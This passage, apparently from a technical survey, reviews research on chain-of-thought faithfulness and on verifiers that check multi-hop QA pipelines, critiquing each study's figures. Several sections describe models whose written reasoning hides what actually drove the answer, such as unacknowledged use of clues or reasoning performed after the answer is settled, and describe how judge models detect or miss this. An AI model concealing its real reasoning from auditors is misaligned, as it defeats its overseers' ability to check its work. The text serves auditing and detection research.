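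The ordering agrees with LIFT's, but the exact rates deserve little weight. The experiment's description mentions 500 queries, while the overall violation rate of 76.7% comes from 30 runs. The rates by subject can't all come from those 30, since a rate of 96% needs at least 23 runs and a rate of 92% in another subject needs at least 12 more, for a total of 35. *Project Ariadne* also interprets an unchanged answer as evidence that the stated reasoning didn't produce the answer, yet reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to what it knew. An agent that rejects a false premise about the climate has read that premise, so its unchanged answer doesn't show that it ignored the step. The high rates do show that an auditor can't count on a planted error in a well-known fact to change the answer.

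Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tested whether a model's answer bypasses its chain of thought by using activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another. They ran each question with and without a chain of thought. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the reasoning positions with activations from the run without reasoning and measured how much the answer's log-probability fell. Overwriting any activations does some damage, so they repeated the procedure at the same number of random positions elsewhere for comparison.

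Their index is (D − C)/(D + C), where D is the fall from patching the reasoning and C is the fall from the control. They set negative values to zero. If D is 0.6 and C is 0.2, the index is 0.5. They also set the index to zero when both falls are tiny, because the ratio would then mostly reflect noise.

On StrategyQA, the index averaged over layers was low for every model. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, while the much larger Phi-4 scored 0.0065. Qwen3-8B scored 0.0014 and Qwen3-4B scored zero. In most models, only a few layers had any effect, so averaging over all layers understates the influence of those few. The figures come from only 20 prompts, and the results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.

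A score of zero doesn't prove that the model bypassed the reasoning, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge. A model can read the reasoning in an early layer and store the result at a later position, such as the word just before the answer. Overwriting the reasoning's positions in a later layer then doesn't change the answer, even though the answer depended on the reasoning. To rule this out, an auditor would have to patch the reasoning at many layers at once.

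### Whether influence fades along a chain

Paul and colleagues compared short chains with long ones, while *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compares positions within a chain. It corrupts one step, deletes everything after it and measures the model's margin, the gap between its scores for the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. It then reports the percentage of the margin lost. A value above 100 means that a wrong answer now scores higher than the correct one, and a value below zero means that the corruption widened the margin.

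The paper tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples per task. On word problems, the average loss was 96.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, 96.1% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 61.5% for Gemma 2 9B. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, the losses were 20.6%, 84.3% and −52.5% respectively. The negative figure means that Gemma became more confident when its reasoning contained an error. Accuracy would not have revealed these differences, because all three models solved nearly every puzzle (99% for Gemma).

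The paper's main claim is that influence peaks 70–85% of the way through a chain and that later steps contribute little. Its figures support this only weakly. Chains had 8, 12 or 16 steps depending on the task, and only three of the nine peaks fall between 70% and 85%. The other six range from 63% to 100%, and for two models on PrOntoQA the peak is the last step. Scores after a peak are also lower by definition, so a decline there is not evidence for the claim.

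Deleting the later steps creates another ambiguity, which the paper acknowledges. If corrupting step 7 has little effect on the final answer, the model may not use step 7, or steps 1 to 6 may already have been enough. Replacing step 7 and keeping the other steps would help distinguish these explanations.

This score uses only the first token of a longer answer, so it could miss a switch between "Chief of Protocol" and "Chief of Staff", which begin with the same word.

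### When a model settles on its answer

Replacing a step shows whether the answer depends on it. Internal methods can also show when the model arrived at its answer, and so whether the answer came before the steps that supposedly produced it. The probes that Cox and colleagues trained are one such method. Others are:

- The **logit lens** applies the model's final output calculation to activations from an earlier layer or point in the text, which shows what the model would say if it had to answer then. The tuned lens adds a small trained correction for each layer.
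- **Patchscopes** inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the model put its content into words.
- **Direction ablation** removes the part of an activation that points towards the answer. If h is the activation and d is a vector of length one in the answer's direction, the new activation is h − α(h · d)d. At α = 1 this component disappears, and at larger values it reverses.

The first two only detect information, which the model may not use. Ablation and patching test whether it does.

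In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on seven reasoning benchmarks. After each step, they used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed if this exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the answer had appeared in the text so far. The two measures agree at a step if the model has committed and the answer has appeared, or if neither has happened. In a ten-step chain where the model commits at step 2 but first writes the answer at step 10, they agree only at steps 1 and 10, or 20% of the time.

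On average, they agreed at 61.9% of steps, and agreement depended more on the benchmark than on the model. It reached 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on PrOntoQA but only 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task.

Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest, with 58.0% of about 168,000 flags, consists of steps where the model keeps writing although its estimated probability hardly changes. They interpret this as text written after the answer is settled. In one sample, 68.4% of the unfaithful steps met the criteria for more than one type, so 58.0% is a share of flags, not of steps or of all reasoning.

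The interpretation is plausible but not certain. A probability can also be stable because it stays low, and in 85% of these cases the model did not meet the separate criterion for committing at least two steps before the text did. The commitment measure tracks only the correct answer, so it would not detect a model that had settled early on "Secretary of State".

There is better evidence that the text of these steps has little effect on the final answer. When Li and colleagues replaced steps that fell only into this type, accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, while replacing other steps reduced accuracy more. Cutting the chain at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. If these steps tend to come late, part of that gain arises because the cut leaves more of the useful reasoning in place.

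Ablation confirmed that the answer's direction influences the output, at least in some settings. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it changed whether the answer was correct in 11 of 20 ProsQA examples (55%). That figure comes from the layer and strength with the largest effect, with strengths tested up to α = 10, so it doesn't show how much the direction matters in an ordinary run.

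Reasoning can still be useful when a model commits to its answer early. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, writing out the reasoning tended to help most where agreement was lowest (a correlation of −0.42), though much of this correlation came from ProsQA and a rank correlation was not significant. The first few steps can help a model find the answer, after which it may write many more. An auditor who reads the whole record would then overestimate how much the later steps contributed.

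### Tasks where the steps do the work

The results are quite different when a model can't find the answer without writing something down. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave models small systems of equations, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, and asked for A. They trained probes to read each variable's value from the activations at every point in the text.

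For Qwen2.5-7B on a three-step problem of this kind, the best probe for A was right 18.1% of the time before the reasoning began and 100% of the time once it was under way. For B, accuracy rose from 22.6% to 100%. The values became readable in the order the model wrote them, and eight other models showed the same pattern on a two-step problem. Probe accuracy for a variable that the answer didn't require never exceeded 44%, so the models apparently didn't compute it.

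Kudo and colleagues then patched in activations from a different problem. Patching the reasoning could change the final answer to that of the other problem, whereas patching the original question had little effect. Each value depended mainly on the equation just before it, which is the chain A₁ → A₂ → F that a pipeline builder hopes for. But the problems were artificial, the models received worked examples in exactly the right format, and they could not have remembered any answer from training. The Corliss Archer question differs on the last point, which matters most for a bypass.

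METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, makes a broader argument of this kind in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It describes the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses when it needs one. A model doesn't need to write down what it can work out at once, so tests that use easy hints will find many omissions. Reasoning that is too complex to do without writing should leave some trace in the text.

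To test this, METR gave three models mathematics questions that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue from which they could work out the answer. A model that then answered correctly must have used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to a brainteaser inside an email exchange. METR measured the probability that the model could decode each clue without reasoning, and counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought if that probability was 1% or less.

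In 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed how it decoded the clue nor admitted using it. This standard is relaxed enough to count a model as faithful if it does the clue's arithmetic but claims to have seen the numbers in a dream. Under a strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

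The count of three is also a minimum, because people reviewed only the runs that OpenAI's o3 had judged unfaithful, and any unfaithful runs that o3 missed went uncounted. METR also used an unnatural prompt that made the models use the clues nearly every time, because without it Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time.

For an auditor, detection may matter more than faithfulness. METR gave o3 the question and the model's reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had solved the problem itself. The o3 detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the clue needed no reasoning. These clues were attached to problems the model could not solve on its own, so a correct answer with no real derivation revealed that it had used one. If only one run in 100 used a clue, though, about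 four in five of the runs the detector flagged would not have used one.

In a pipeline, a user's guess that Temple was Secretary of State is a clue the model can copy without reasoning, so METR's argument gives no assurance that the record will mention it. A missing derivation wouldn't look suspicious either, because readers don't expect one for a single fact. The argument applies better to long comparisons, calculations and plans, where the model has to work through the steps.

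### When the test changes what it tests

Like the causal graph, replacement tests assume that an intervention leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *Schrödinger's CoT* with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They had the model add pairs of three-digit numbers in stages, changed one digit in an intermediate sum and checked whether the next number it wrote followed the change. Averaged over the stages, it did so only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy a finished sum, it wrote the original number about half the time.

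Kang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had failed to use its steps or had detected the error and searched elsewhere for the right number. They controlled the model's attention, which determines how much it uses each earlier part of the text, and focused on the second addition.

| Attention during the test | Next number follows the changed digit |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
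| Fixed to patterns from other altered runs | 14.7% |
| Fixed to patterns from unaltered runs | 73.3% |

With attention fixed as in an ordinary run, the model followed the changed digit more than three times as often. The middle row shows that fixing attention alone does not produce the increase. An ordinary test would therefore suggest that the model depends little on this step, even though it may normally depend on the step heavily and stop doing so because of the error.

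Fixing attention is also an intervention. It prevents the model from checking the number even if it normally would, so 73.3% isn't a reliable measure of normal dependence either. The result also comes from one stage of a simple task that the model may not need written steps to do. Even so, the result weakens any audit that reports an unchanged answer as proof that the model bypassed the step, including *Project Ariadne*'s. A changed answer is easier to interpret because it shows that the step can affect the answer, even if the measured size of the effect is inaccurate.

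An auditor without access to a model's internals can read what the model writes after a step is changed to include an error. Kang and colleagues let GPT-OSS-20B continue freely from such a step and labelled 60 continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In another 13.3%, it reasoned with the error and then gave the right answer without mentioning the contradiction. In 10.0%, it added an unnecessary step to make the error fit. The last two groups are clearly unfaithful, but a test that only compares final answers would not distinguish them from explicit corrections. Even an explicit correction can mislead, since the model may have detected the error only because it conflicted with an answer it already had.

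Using a wrong sub-answer that the pipeline produced in another run, such as "Janet Waldo", as the replacement may also reduce the problem. Such an answer will probably look less suspicious than a flat denial that Temple was in the film, and it is the kind of error the auditor wants to know about.

### How well detectors find unfaithful reasoning

Most of these experiments measure how often a model's reasoning is unfaithful on average, but an auditor usually has a single record and wants to know whether that one is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, answering questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful. Of the 790 chains that reached a correct answer, they labelled 185 unfaithful.

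They then compared eleven detectors, including a random baseline. Some apply the tests of Lanham and colleagues to each chain by adding a mistake, removing steps or asking for an early answer. Others use the model's token probabilities, and two use a language model to judge the text. The table shows selected detectors' F1 scores, out of 100, averaged over the four subjects.

| Detector | Chains from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | Chains from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
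|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.8 | 24.6 |
| Removing steps | 37.1 | 35.2 |
| Early answer | 45.4 | 36.5 |
| Adding a mistake | 52.1 | 37.6 |
| Judge, step by step | 64.0 | 45.2 |
| Judge, whole chain | 72.2 | 52.3 |

The judge that reads the whole chain did best on average, but there were exceptions. On Gemini's biology chains, for example, it scored 42.5, while removing steps scored 66.7. Shen and colleagues put the judges' typical range at 65 to 77, which is fair for the two smaller models but much too high for the other two. On Gemini's algebra chains, the best judge scored 41.6.

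Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models produce more deceptively plausible reasoning, which makes unfaithfulness harder to detect. But much of the drop in F1 may be due to there being fewer unfaithful chains to find, which lowers F1 even for random guessing. On the stronger models, guessing scored 15 points lower and the whole-chain judge 20 points lower, so the judge's lead over guessing shrank only from 32 points to 28.

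Adding a mistake worked best on algebra, where it scored 66.7 on Llama's chains, nearly as high as the judges. In algebra, each step usually depends on the one before. In factual questions, the added mistake is often in a step that the answer didn't need, or contradicts information the model already has.

The labels also give the judges an advantage. The experts could not see how the models reached their answers, so they looked for visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations, which a judge can also find in the text. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human judgement applies here. The flawless-looking run on the Corliss Archer question shows none of these signs, so both the experts and the judge would probably pass it even if the model had ignored its steps. A replacement test might flag that run and lose points on the benchmark for doing so.

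## Checking each sub-answer with a verifier

A replacement test shows whether the final answer depends on a sub-answer, but not whether the sub-answer is right. If the final answer does depend on it, a mistake such as "Janet Waldo" will reach the user unless something catches it. A verifier, a model or procedure that judges another component's steps or answers, is supposed to catch such mistakes.

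### Who checks, against what, and when

The verifier can be the same model that wrote the sub-answer, a separate model or a set of fixed rules. It can compare the sub-answer with what it learned in training, with retrieved documents or with earlier steps. It can run before the next step, while a correction can still change the outcome, or after the pipeline has finished.

These choices determine which errors the verifier misses. A model that checks from memory may accept that Janet Waldo played Corliss Archer in the film, because she played the role on the radio. A verifier that reads the film's page can catch this error if the search found the page. A verifier that only compares steps with each other will detect a conflict if one step names Waldo and the next names Temple, but it will accept a run that names Waldo throughout.

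Fixed rules take the least compute and are the easiest to inspect. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a search agent has to attach a certificate to every step after its initial search. The certificate cites a passage and a sentence, and names the search target or answer that the sentence is meant to justify. One rule checks that the sentence occurs in the passage, which catches invented quotations. Another checks that the target or answer matches what the agent did. Neither rule tests whether the sentence answers the question, so a genuine sentence about Waldo's radio role would pass both checks if the agent cited it for the answer "Janet Waldo".

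*LM²* (Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty, 2024) is an early example of checking each sub-answer before the next step. In this system for mathematics and exam questions, one model writes sub-questions, another answers them, and a third, the verifier, checks each answer. A sub-answer enters the shared context only if the verifier approves it. The verifier also sorts mistakes by type, and the pipeline writes a new sub-question after any mistake other than a plain calculation error. This helps when the old sub-question caused the mistake.

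### Checking claims one at a time

Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023, showed the value of checking each claim separately. Working only from memory, a single model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its facts, answers those questions, and revises the draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 65B for lists such as politicians born in Boston. Only about 17% of the names were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. It therefore often had the information to reject its own entries.

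Precision on these lists rose from 0.17 to 0.29 when the model wrote and answered the questions in one prompt, and to 0.36 when it answered them without seeing the draft. The revision also removed some correct names, lowering the average from 0.59 to 0.38 per list. On a harder set of lists, precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. In examples from ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with whatever claim a yes/no question contained. A pipeline should therefore ask "Who portrayed Corliss Archer in the 1945 film?" and compare the answers, instead of asking "Did Janet Waldo portray her?"

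*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives good reason to expect that memory checks can work. Eight open models trained on invented facts could recognise a fact as true before they could produce it. However, when the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave only the new answer but still accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Memory checks are therefore a poor safeguard for facts that change, such as who holds a government post.

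The other 2023 method checks claims against documents. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, split a summary into claims and had a model estimate the probability that the sources support each one. The probability that the whole summary is correct is then the product:

P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

The method multiplies the probabilities for each step, so a two-step pipeline with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a product of 0.72. It should flag a summary when the product falls below a threshold, although the paper has "greater than", apparently by mistake.

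Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the claims are independent. If both sub-answers rely on the same page, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the true probability that both are right could be as high as 0.8. The product also shrinks as claims are added. Ten claims at 0.95 each give only 0.60, so a threshold chosen for two-hop questions would flag many sound ten-step runs.

On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can detect invented claims in a summary, the method was 76.2% accurate with GPT-4, barely better than ordinary chain of thought at 75.5%. It helped the weaker ChatGPT more, raising accuracy from 61.2% to 71.2%. George and Stuhlmüller also read about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with every approval but only 66% of the objections.

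Separate checks also produced better corrections. When George and Stuhlmüller had GPT-4 look for all the false claims in its summary and then revise it, the number of detected errors rose from 1.55 to 2.13 per summary. When they gave GPT-4 critiques of individual claims instead, the number fell from 1.26 to 0.69.

### SAFE: correcting a step before the next one

An early mistake can mislead later steps, so it makes sense to check each step as the model writes it. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, describe a system that does this with a separate verifier, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for the purpose. It works as follows:

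1. **Write one step.** The answering model reads the question and ten passages. It then states one fact from one passage, which it must cite, or draws one conclusion from earlier steps. Each step should correspond to a single triple, which is two entities joined by a relation, such as (Shirley Temple, portrayed Corliss Archer in, *Kiss and Tell*).
2. **Judge it.** The verifier reads the question, the passages and all the steps so far. It accepts the new step or assigns it an error category.
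3. **Explain the error.** For a rejected step, the verifier writes a diagnosis of what is wrong and guidance on what to do next.
4. **Retry.** The answering model revises the step, with at most three retries, and continues from the corrected version.

The verifier considers four categories in a fixed order:

- **Procedural** errors are steps that don't advance the argument, for example because they repeat an earlier one or go off topic.
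- **Attribution** errors are claims that the passages contradict or don't support, and claims that skip a necessary link.
- **Logical** errors are conclusions that don't follow from the earlier steps.
- **Final answer** errors occur when the steps are sound but the answer doesn't follow from them or isn't what the question asked for.

If the model cited the *Meet Corliss Archer* page for the claim that Waldo was in the film, the verifier should report an attribution error. The diagnosis would be that the page is about a radio comedy, and the guidance would be to look for the cast on the film's page. In a very similar published example, the question was about Lake Eden in Alberta, but the model took the lake's location from a passage about the town of Eden, New York. The model accepted this step when it checked its own work, while the separate verifier directed it to the right passage.

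Kwon and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. They compared SAFE to the same step-by-step procedure without checking, and to a version in which each model checked its own steps. To measure accuracy, they used a language model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference.

| Average over five models | No checking | Self-checking | SAFE |
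|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, main judge (%) | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.6 |
| Accuracy, second judge (%) | 73.2 | 69.6 | 85.0 |
| Exact match with the reference (%) | 48.9 | 52.4 | 61.5 |

SAFE raised accuracy by 8.8 points on average, while self-checking lowered it. In the main results, self-checking helped only Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy rose from 66.6% to 74.3%. But on a 300-question subset its accuracy fell from 66.3% to 56.7%, so this exception is doubtful. Exact matches rose with self-checking even though accuracy fell, perhaps because the extra pass reworded some answers to be closer to the reference answers.

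Part of SAFE's gain probably comes from the verifier answering the question itself. Its guidance on the lake question was to write that Lake Eden is in Alberta. All five models also scored between 84% and 86% with SAFE, however well they did alone, as one would expect if the verifier supplied much of the answer. When Kwon and colleagues gave three of the models the diagnosis without the guidance, average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 81.4%, compared with 86.0% for both together. Pointing out errors therefore accounts for a little over half of the gain on these models.

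Procedural errors, mostly repetition and irrelevance, made up 64.1% of the errors the verifier found, so many of the rejected steps were not false. Correcting these errors may help the model finish the question, but it does little to show how many false sub-answers SAFE removes.

The main experiment also gave the models all the evidence they needed, mixed with irrelevant passages, whereas a real search often misses some of it. In a test on 100 questions per dataset, Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage and trained the verifier to write a search query for the missing information. Average accuracy was 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it. For the Corliss Archer question, the verifier would have to notice that the cast list was missing and search for it, rather than accept a name from memory.

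Stronger models benefited less. On 300 questions, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 86.7% to 90.0% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 85.0% to 88.0%, gains of about ten and nine questions. Both did worse when they checked themselves.

### Faults in the benchmarks

A verifier can only learn from examples whose steps are sound, so Kwon and colleagues audited the three datasets before training their verifier. They used a language model to extract triples from the passages supplied with each question, then looked for a path through the triples from the question to the reference answer. They found no such path for 3% of the validation questions in HotpotQA, 7% in 2WikiMultihopQA and 14% in MuSiQue.

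Some of these questions are clearly faulty. One asks for the nationality of the director of *3000 Nights*. The passage describes her as Palestinian, but the reference answer is "Lebanon". Another asks where the composer Erich Wolfgang Korngold died, but the passages give only the year. A model that gives the reference answer to such a question has either guessed or used its memory, so a verifier is right to reject that answer.

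The audit also rejected some sound questions, such as one about the home city of a newspaper that sponsors a peace initiative, even though the passages state every link. The percentages therefore measure how many questions this audit could not confirm, and are only a rough guide to how many are faulty. SAFE was scored on the questions that passed, so its accuracy may be somewhat higher than it would be on the full datasets. The filtering did help in training. When Kwon and colleagues added 5,300 rejected examples to the verifier's training data, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 83.0%.

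### Can a model audit its own reasoning?

A method from April 2026 seems to contradict the poor results for self-checking. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, have one model write four lines of reasoning in different styles, such as one that starts from assumptions and one that starts from evidence. The system selects two that differ in structure. The model then audits them for six kinds of violation:

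- missing assumptions
- unmet preconditions
- unjustified inferences
- circular reasoning
- contradictions
- overgeneralisation

Each finding comes with a test that a repair must pass. The model edits only the faulty part and audits the result again, for up to ten rounds.

With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, the share of runs with no detected violation rose from 25% for ordinary chain of thought to 81%, and exact matches rose from 38.3% to 43.7%. Yuan and colleagues call the first increase an improvement in faithfulness, but they define an unfaithful step as one that the available information doesn't support, so their measure is closer to groundedness.

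The paper's ablation shows that the audit was not what improved the answers. Exact matches were 43.8% without the audit and 44.0% without the repairs, both slightly above the full method's 43.7%. The pattern was the same on 2WikiMultihopQA. The improvement must come from other parts of the method, such as writing several lines of reasoning and choosing between them.

The audit reduced the number of violations, but the same audit both guided the repairs and scored the results. If the auditor overlooks the error about Waldo, the repair will leave it in place and the run will still score as clean. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest, since self-checking lowered accuracy in one and left it about the same in the other.

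### GraphRail: comparing three graphs

A developer can have a language model extract claims and use fixed rules to compare them, rather than asking the model for a verdict. Jeon and colleagues' verifier, GraphRail, uses a small language model to convert the question, the retrieved documents and each reasoning step into triples. The triples form graphs of claims and requirements, so the arrows don't represent causes as they do in a causal graph.

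The question graph lists what the answer requires, with placeholders for unknown names. For the Corliss Archer question, it might contain:

- (ENT₁, portrayed, Corliss Archer)
- (ENT₁, acted in, *Kiss and Tell*)
- (ENT₁, held government position, ENT₂)

For each requirement, GraphRail finds the three most similar triples in the document graph and compares them field by field, ignoring the unknown fields. A candidate's score is that of its weakest field:

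A(q, c) = min over known fields f of s_f(q, c)

Here q is the requirement, c is the candidate triple and s_f is the similarity of field f. GraphRail accepts the best candidate if it scores at least 0.60. Suppose it has already filled in Temple for ENT₁ and is comparing the third requirement with (Shirley Temple, was born in, Santa Monica). If the names match perfectly at 1.0 and the relations score 0.3, the average of 0.65 would pass. GraphRail uses the minimum, 0.3, so it correctly rejects the match.

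GraphRail repeats the comparison with the reasoning graph and then assigns one of six diagnoses. The table shows how each would apply to the requirement about Temple's office. Some of their conditions overlap, so GraphRail uses the first diagnosis that fits.

| Diagnosis | Retrieved documents | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Temple was Chief of Protocol | Temple was Secretary of State |
| Unsupported | Nothing about her office | Temple was Secretary of State |
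| Grounded | Temple was Chief of Protocol | Temple was Chief of Protocol |
| Unused | Temple was Chief of Protocol | Nothing about her office |
| Open | Nothing about her office | Her office is still to be found |
| Missing | Nothing about her office | Nothing about her office |

These diagnoses call for different repairs. "Missing" and "open" suggest another search, whereas "conflict" suggests that the model should reread what it has.

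The results depend heavily on the extraction. If the question graph omits the requirement about *Kiss and Tell*, then (Janet Waldo, portrayed, Corliss Archer) meets every requirement for the actress in the graph. GraphRail could also report a conflict between two true values of the same fact, for example if the matched document triple gives Temple's post as ambassador to Ghana and the reasoning gives Chief of Protocol.

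When GraphRail audits a finished run, it compares each claim only with documents that the agent had retrieved before writing that claim. This is a sensible test of groundedness, because the agent can't have based a claim on documents it hadn't yet retrieved. GraphRail marks the whole run as faulty if any claim is unsupported or in conflict, or if any requirement is missing at the end.

### What high recall costs

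Jeon and colleagues compared GraphRail with three language models acting as judges: GPT-4.1-mini and two smaller systems, Self-RAG and IBM Granite. On Search-R1's HotpotQA runs, the best version of GraphRail had 96.0% recall and 58.1% precision, compared with 56.2% recall and 82.8% precision for GPT-4.1-mini.

The failure analysis found no error in 226 of the 500 runs (45.2%), which leaves 274 faulty runs. Assuming the same share applies to the labels behind the scores, GraphRail caught about 263 of the faulty runs (0.960 × 274). At a precision of 58.1%, it must have flagged about 453 runs in all (263/0.581), including about 190 of the 226 clean ones.

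The table also includes the other judges and a trivial verifier that flags every run. F6 is a version of F1 that gives much more weight to recall.

| Verifier | Faulty runs caught (of 274) | Clean runs flagged (of 226) | F1 | F6 | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRail | 263 | 190 | 72.4 | 94.3 | 56 |
| IBM Granite | 173 | 61 | 68.1 | 63.4 | 68 |
| Self-RAG | 167 | 84 | 63.6 | 61.0 | 62 |
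| GPT-4.1-mini | 154 | 32 | 67.0 | 56.7 | 71 |
| Flag every run | 274 | 226 | 70.8 | 97.8 | 50 |

GraphRail's F1 is less than two points higher than that of flagging every run, and its F6, the score that Jeon and colleagues emphasise, is lower. On the other two datasets, the same version of GraphRail has F1 scores of 89.1 and 96.4, slightly below the roughly 90.5 and 96.8 that flagging every run would score. An auditor who read only the flagged HotpotQA runs would skip 47 of the 500, and 11 of those would be faulty. With GPT-4.1-mini, the auditor could skip 314, but about 120 of those would be faulty, so neither version is good enough to replace reading the runs.

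The result depends on the assumed base rate. The failure analysis puts 9.2% of the runs in a category of other faults, mainly near misses. If the labels used to compute the scores count these as clean, only 45.6% of the runs are faulty. GraphRail would then flag about 58% of the clean runs instead of 84%. Its F1 would be about ten points higher than that of flagging everything, but its F6 would still be lower.

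One reason for so many false alarms may be the rule that flags a whole run if the verifier rejects a single claim. If a clean run contains eight claims and the verifier wrongly rejects each with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, it will flag the run 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, of the time. Longer runs need more accurate checks to keep the false-alarm rate from rising.

*StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a checker that flags everything has an F1 of 2w/(1 + w) for detecting wrong answers, where w is the share of questions with wrong answers. In the paper's tests, a checker that used GPT-5-mini at every stage flagged nearly every step and tied for the highest score, 91.4, although its balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than chance.

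Their own checker uses a language model to find a relevant quotation and a smaller model to decide whether the quotation implies the claim. If it doesn't, the checker assigns one of three types of gap, which determines the repair. The agent should retract the claim if the evidence contradicts it, search again if the evidence is irrelevant, and look for a connecting fact if the evidence is relevant but insufficient. For a claim about the film, a sentence about Waldo's radio role would probably be relevant but insufficient.

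Ji and colleagues recommend scoring individual steps, and StepGap has an F1 of 72.0 on this task. But 59% of the 181 steps in their test contain a gap, so flagging every step would score about 74. Balanced accuracy is more informative here because flagging every step would score only 50%. They report a balanced accuracy of 60.6% for StepGap and 51.5% for MiniCheck, an existing fact-checker, although StepGap's precision and recall imply about 65%. These figures are close enough to chance that a developer shouldn't rely on the flags alone.

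### Using the verdict during a run

False alarms have a different effect when the verifier's feedback goes back to the agent. Jeon and colleagues tested such feedback with the same version of GraphRail. Search-R1's exact-match rate rose from 38.8% to 45.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 11.2% to 14.6% on MuSiQue, but only from 56.6% to 57.4% on HotpotQA. The rate for ReAct, which also alternates reasoning and search, fell from 42.0% to 39.0% on HotpotQA and from 42.8% to 39.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

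Jeon and colleagues attribute ReAct's losses to its format, in which the feedback blends into the retrieved evidence. False alarms are another possible cause, since an agent may abandon a sound claim when a verifier wrongly flags it. During a run, GraphRail also uses newly retrieved documents, so its false-alarm rate may differ from the rate in the audit. A developer should measure how often feedback changes right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones.

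Ji and colleagues used their verifier's verdicts as rewards in training. Over three training runs, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average exact match from 32.1% to 35.4%, but the same rewards, whose size they had tuned on Qwen, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 28.1% to 25.4%. A verifier that helps one agent can evidently harm another, even when it judges both equally well.

### Errors that the verifier shares

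A verifier is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with six small open-weight models that answered questions about medical images and then checked their own answers in a fresh context. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

To test whether the models were simply lenient, Jin and colleagues had each one judge wrong answers from all six, with the source hidden. After adjusting for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and how easy the errors were to accept, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high if the answer was its own. For example, a model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% of its own at the lower ratio and 93% at the higher one.

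When the models acted as verifiers and answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. Disagreement between the two attempts could therefore expose at most about a fifth of the errors. A fresh context prevents copying, but if the model has incorrectly learned that Waldo was in the film, it will probably give that answer both times.

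Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. Their method has the model answer again without seeing its first answer, then identify a visible detail that would distinguish the two answers. A fresh call checks the image for that detail alone, and the result determines whether the first answer stands. This reduced wrong acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. In an earlier trial of the idea, the check caught 23.9% of the wrong acceptances but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

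The experiment used images, and results may differ for text, but the same approach is easy to apply to documents. For the Corliss Archer question, the verifier would check whether the cited page describes the 1945 film or the radio series, using a question that mentions neither actress. This question is easier to answer from the page than the original one, and the answer would rule out Waldo.

Using a different model as the verifier should also reduce shared errors, but models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes. A better answering model can also make errors harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 answering models and found that strong models' wrong solutions tend to be internally consistent, because the later steps follow from an early mistake. Weak models' solutions more often contain contradictions, which make their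 errors easy to detect. A developer who upgrades the answering model should therefore test the verifier again.

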